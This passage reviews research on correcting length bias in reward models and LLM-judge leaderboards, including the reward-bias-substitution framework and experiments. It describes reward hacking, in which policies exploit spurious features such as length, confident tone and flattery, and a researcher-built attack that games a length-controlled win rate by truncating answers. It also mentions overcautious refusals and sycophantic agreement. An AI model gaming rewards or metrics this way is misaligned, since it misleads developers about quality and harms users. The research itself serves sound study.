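The correction makes the benchmark much less sensitive to instructions about length. When GPT-4 Turbo was told to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers, and when told to give as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. After the correction, these figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation between the benchmark and people's votes on the Arena site from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for that improvement is weaker (p = 0.07).

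### Gaming the length-controlled measure

Dubois and colleagues tried to game their own measure by cutting nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Almost every loss then came with a very short answer, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. This set of answers had an ordinary win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. A mild penalty on c, which makes the regression attribute losses to the model term first, reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

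Simpler corrections can be easier to game. One alternative computes separate win rates for questions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and questions where it is shorter, then averages the two. The same attack raised this average by 40.8 points, though anyone who read the answers would notice the attack.

Ordinary changes in length still have some effect on length-controlled win rates. Lamparth and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues' work on length instructions, in which one model's rate varied between 23% and 29% depending only on the length requested.

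Like some corrections to reward models, the regression can remove credit for useful content that comes with length, such as a step that a shorter answer leaves out. Instead of using the regression, Hu and colleagues compare answers with reference answers of similar length, but this also assumes that a fair comparison requires equal length.

### Style control on public leaderboards

In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group behind the Arena site, applied the same idea to people's votes. The leaderboard estimates each model's strength with a Bradley-Terry regression, and the new version added four features of the answers: length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Arena explains that the difference in length gets its own score, as each model does. With these controls, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o for first place on hard prompts, and Llama 3.1 405B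 rose to third.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also controls for emoji and for how positive an answer sounds. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Length's coefficient in this regression was 0.238, about eight times that of headers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard from September 2025 that controls for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

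These controls help rank models whose answers differ in style. They are less useful for checking a correction, because they produce an adjusted measure of quality without reporting which features of the answers changed. A model that now flatters users instead of padding its answers could keep the same rank.

### Five possible outcomes

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies trained from the same reference policy, one against the original reward and the other against the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed, and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if it carries no further information about quality once we know the prompt and the answer's other features.

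| True quality | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

If a length correction succeeds, a policy might stop padding its road-salt answers and use the space for a missing fact. If those better answers also flatter the reader more, the correction has side effects. In substitution, the answers get shorter and more flattering, but their quality stays the same or falls. In overcorrection, the policy drops facts that readers needed. A correction has "no effect" if quality and the other features stay the same, even if the answers get shorter.

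Overcorrection can have two causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker version would help. Or it may have removed something useful for judging quality, in which case it would not improve on the original reward at any strength.

The definitions count a change in either direction. A correction that lowered accuracy and made answers *less* flattering would also count as harmful substitution, although the policy would not have begun to exploit flattery. In the paper's mathematical example of substitution, the second rewarded feature likewise becomes less common. A developer who finds substitution therefore still has to check which way the other feature changed and why.

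### Why scores on a fixed test set cannot separate them

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of stored answers. To see what such a test can miss, suppose a reward model's score is the sum of terms for length, confident tone and accuracy. Readers benefit only from accuracy, so the other two features are spurious. The correction removes the term for length but leaves the one for tone. The three features are uncorrelated in the test set, so the corrected scores don't correlate with length and the correction seems to have worked.

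But the features may be correlated in the reference policy's answers. By the covariance rule, removing the length term changes the average of every other feature by minus its covariance with length, divided by beta. The next table applies this rule to five possible reference policies, with a beta of 1 and all features measured in standard deviations.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
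|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

In the third row, for example, the reference policy's longer answers are more hedged and more accurate. Without a reward for length, the policy writes fewer of them, so its answers become more confident and less accurate.

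The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in every row, so any score computed from the test set must be the same too, even if the test set includes the true quality of each answer. Lamparth and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem with four reference policies much like those in the first four rows. Adding features or more difficult answers to the test set would not help, because the missing information is about the reference policy.

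The theorem depends on letting the reference policy vary while the test set stays fixed. This is realistic for a public reward model, which many developers will use with different starting models. The theorem is less of an obstacle for a developer who knows the starting model, because if the test answers come from that model and beta is known, the developer can weight each answer by exp(reward/beta) to estimate what the trained policy would write. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely produces. The theorem shows that the four outcomes in its proof are possible, but not how often each occurs.

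A fixed test set that records only which answer scores higher also misses changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged, but the trained policy behaves as if beta had doubled. A correction that shrinks the spread of the scores can therefore weaken training as a whole, and the developer may mistake the result for the effect of removing a bias.

Test sets can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models of varying quality. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. A developer can reasonably use such scores to choose which reward models to try, but they leave much of the variation in results unexplained.

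### What the trained policy's answers add

A second theorem shows that measuring the outputs of both trained policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by changes in average quality and in the averages of other features, all of which can be measured from the outputs.

This is hard in practice because the developer needs a measure of true quality and a complete list of spurious features, and the theorem provides neither. If the list omits flattery, the developer will not see that flattery has increased. If the quality measure is a judge that scores flattering responses higher, the increase may even look like an improvement in quality.

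### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on chat prompts, using a Skywork reward model. They tested length penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, with four random seeds at each setting. The table gives the averages, with 95% intervals for the main results.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
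|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The strongest penalty reduced accuracy by 15 points on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words, but had no clear effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The model's stated confidence, which is the probability it gives that its answer is right, also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer, the chance that the right one had the higher confidence fell from 72% to 65%.

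The runs without a penalty stayed close to the original model on all of these measures except length. This is good evidence that the penalty, not reinforcement learning alone, caused the changes. But the model trained with the penalty became overconfident mostly because it got more answers wrong. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy widened by 19 points, and lower accuracy accounts for 15 of them.

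The researchers interpret the result as harmful substitution, in which training that had favoured longer answers now favours more confident ones. Reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, and hedges add length, so a length penalty further encourages the policy to drop them.

### Are terse answers simply less accurate?

A simpler explanation is that the penalty taught a small model to say less, which made it worse at recalling facts. This fits the drop on TriviaQA. It also fits the MMLU result, because a multiple-choice test requires only a letter.

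Two points count against this explanation, though neither is decisive. Brevity alone gives no reason to expect the model to state higher probabilities, and the answer to a trivia question is usually just a name or a date, which leaves little to cut. But the rise in stated confidence was only 4 points. The researchers also measured length on 50 chat prompts, not on TriviaQA, so they can't rule out that the original model wrote something useful before its answers and the trained one did not. They did not check whether the penalised models refused more questions.

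Under the paper's definitions, the result counts as harmful substitution whichever explanation is right, because accuracy fell and confidence changed, and neither needs to have caused the other. If confidence had stayed at 0.80, the same loss of accuracy would have counted as overcorrection. The label therefore depends on a 4-point change in confidence, although most of the harm is the 15-point drop in accuracy, which is consistent with both explanations.

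Further experiments could distinguish these explanations. One could ask the unpenalised model to answer as briefly as the penalised one. If its accuracy fell as far, brevity would be enough to explain the loss. Lamparth and colleagues also suggest checking whether the reward model gives higher scores to answers with higher stated confidence, comparing only answers of the same length to the same prompt. They did not run this check.

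The strength of the penalty also matters. Training without a penalty had lengthened the answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens during training. The 4-point penalty brought them back to about their original length, with a loss of accuracy too small to distinguish from chance. The clear harm came with the 8-point penalty, which made the answers 22 tokens shorter than the original model's. The experiment is therefore better evidence about shortening answers below their original length than about removing a bias that training had added.

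Other work suggests that a policy might turn to features other than confidence. Miao and colleagues applied a similar penalty in PPO and found that the policy still got worse late in training, this time through overcautious refusals, although they showed this with examples and did not measure it against an unpenalised policy. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy separately audited the same Skywork reward model for 17 suspicious features. The reward model favoured ten that a strong judge model disfavoured, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations from officials.

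### Re-testing two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two corrections for reward models that had already been trained: Huang and colleagues' regression on length, and Fein and colleagues' edit that removes a direction. Five reward models each chose the best of 64 answers to each chat prompt and school mathematics problem.

Across all the chat answers, the regression cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Best-of-N depends on the correlations within prompts, and these were very different, as they were in Fein and colleagues' own tests. The last column shows how often the corrected model's choice beat the original model's, after controlling for length.

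| Reward model | Chat, before → after | Mathematics, before → after | Win rate on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 0.297 → 0.015 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI (Llama, 8B) | −0.061 → −0.099 | 0.030 → 0.146 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 0.134 → −0.065 | 0.022 → 0.112 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3, 8B) | 0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → 0.134 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3, 0.6B) | 0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → 0.074 | 51.2% |

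After the regression, the four newer models favoured shorter answers to chat prompts and longer solutions to mathematics problems. Differences between prompts probably explain this. Hard problems tend to get long solutions with low scores, so the fitted curve falls as length increases. Subtracting that curve then gives extra points to the longer of two solutions to the same problem.

The effects on quality were mostly small. All five win rates were within two points of 50%, and only two were significantly below it. The clearest loss was in mathematics, where AllenAI's model chose a correct solution 67.9% of the time after the regression, down from 71.5%.

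Fein and colleagues' edit moved the within-prompt correlation on chat towards zero for all five models. Four of them then made better choices, with win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%, but AllenAI's model had a win rate of 46.2%, the worst result for either method, even though its correlation had shrunk from −0.061 to −0.011. So a correlation near zero, even within prompts, does not guarantee better answers. The re-test shares three authors with the paper that introduced the edit, so a re-test by other researchers would be useful.

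These tests show that a correction can pass its own test and still make a reward model's choices worse. But they didn't measure confidence, flattery or any other feature besides length, so they can't show whether the cause was overcorrection or substitution.

### What published studies measured

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes only from the re-test. Another 12 reported better answers from the trained policy but did not track a stated list of other features. These include ODIN, FiMi-RM, and Kim and colleagues' rewritten preference pairs. The remaining 13 either did not measure the correction's effect on the policy's quality or did not separate that effect from those of other changes.

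This finding concerns missing measurements, and most of the 30 methods may work well. For the group of 12, better answers from the trained policy are evidence of benefit, whether or not some other feature also changed. Some cases also depend on the reviewers' judgement. For example, the length penalty that Park and colleagues added to DPO lowered the win rate on one summarisation task from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues described the drop as not statistically significant, but the reviewers estimate that it was significant.

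### Length and agreement with the user

A length correction might change how often a model agrees with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged all of these people to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were on average 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post. One reason may be that telling people tactfully that they were wrong takes more words.

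If a reference policy's answers follow this pattern, a length penalty will favour agreement. The effect in training depends on whether a model's shorter answers to a post tend to agree more than its longer answers to the same post. The dataset can't show this because it has only one answer per model for each post. When the models gave a one-word verdict in a separate query, the verdict had no reliable association with the length of their full answers.

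The training experiment found no clear effect either. The researchers asked the trained models questions and then challenged their answers. The models abandoned 58% of their correct answers with no penalty, 65% with the middle penalty and 60% with the strongest. The original model already abandoned 65%, so there may have been little room for an increase. Abandoning an answer when challenged is also different from endorsing someone's behaviour.

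### Checks before calling a correction a success

Lamparth and colleagues recommend a set of checks, most of which require some training or best-of-N sampling:

1. Optimise against both the original and the corrected reward, from the same starting model, and compare the answers.
2. Measure quality with something other than the reward model or a judge that shares its preferences.
3. Measure at least length, confidence and agreement with the user in both sets of answers.
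4. Compute correlations with length within each prompt as well as across all answers.
5. Report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction.
6. Repeat the comparison with a starting model from a different family, and with a correction fitted to different data.
7. If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction.

The sixth check matters because the data used to fit a correction can determine the outcome. In one of the paper's simulations, the score rose with length along a curve. Fitting the correction to data with a different average length changed the result from harmful substitution to success with side effects, even though the reward model and starting policy were the same.

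A correction can pass these checks too easily in a small study. The paper suggests ignoring any change within the margin of error, and a study with few answers has a wide margin. Checking many features has the opposite problem, since one may seem to change by chance. Averages can also hide a change. A policy that became more confident when wrong and less confident when right could have the same average confidence as before.

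Even a large, careful study can detect changes only in the features it measures. For example, this experiment would not have detected it if the penalised Llama models had started mentioning goblins. The researchers acknowledge this limit and recommend claiming "no substitution within the measured panel" instead of no substitution at all.
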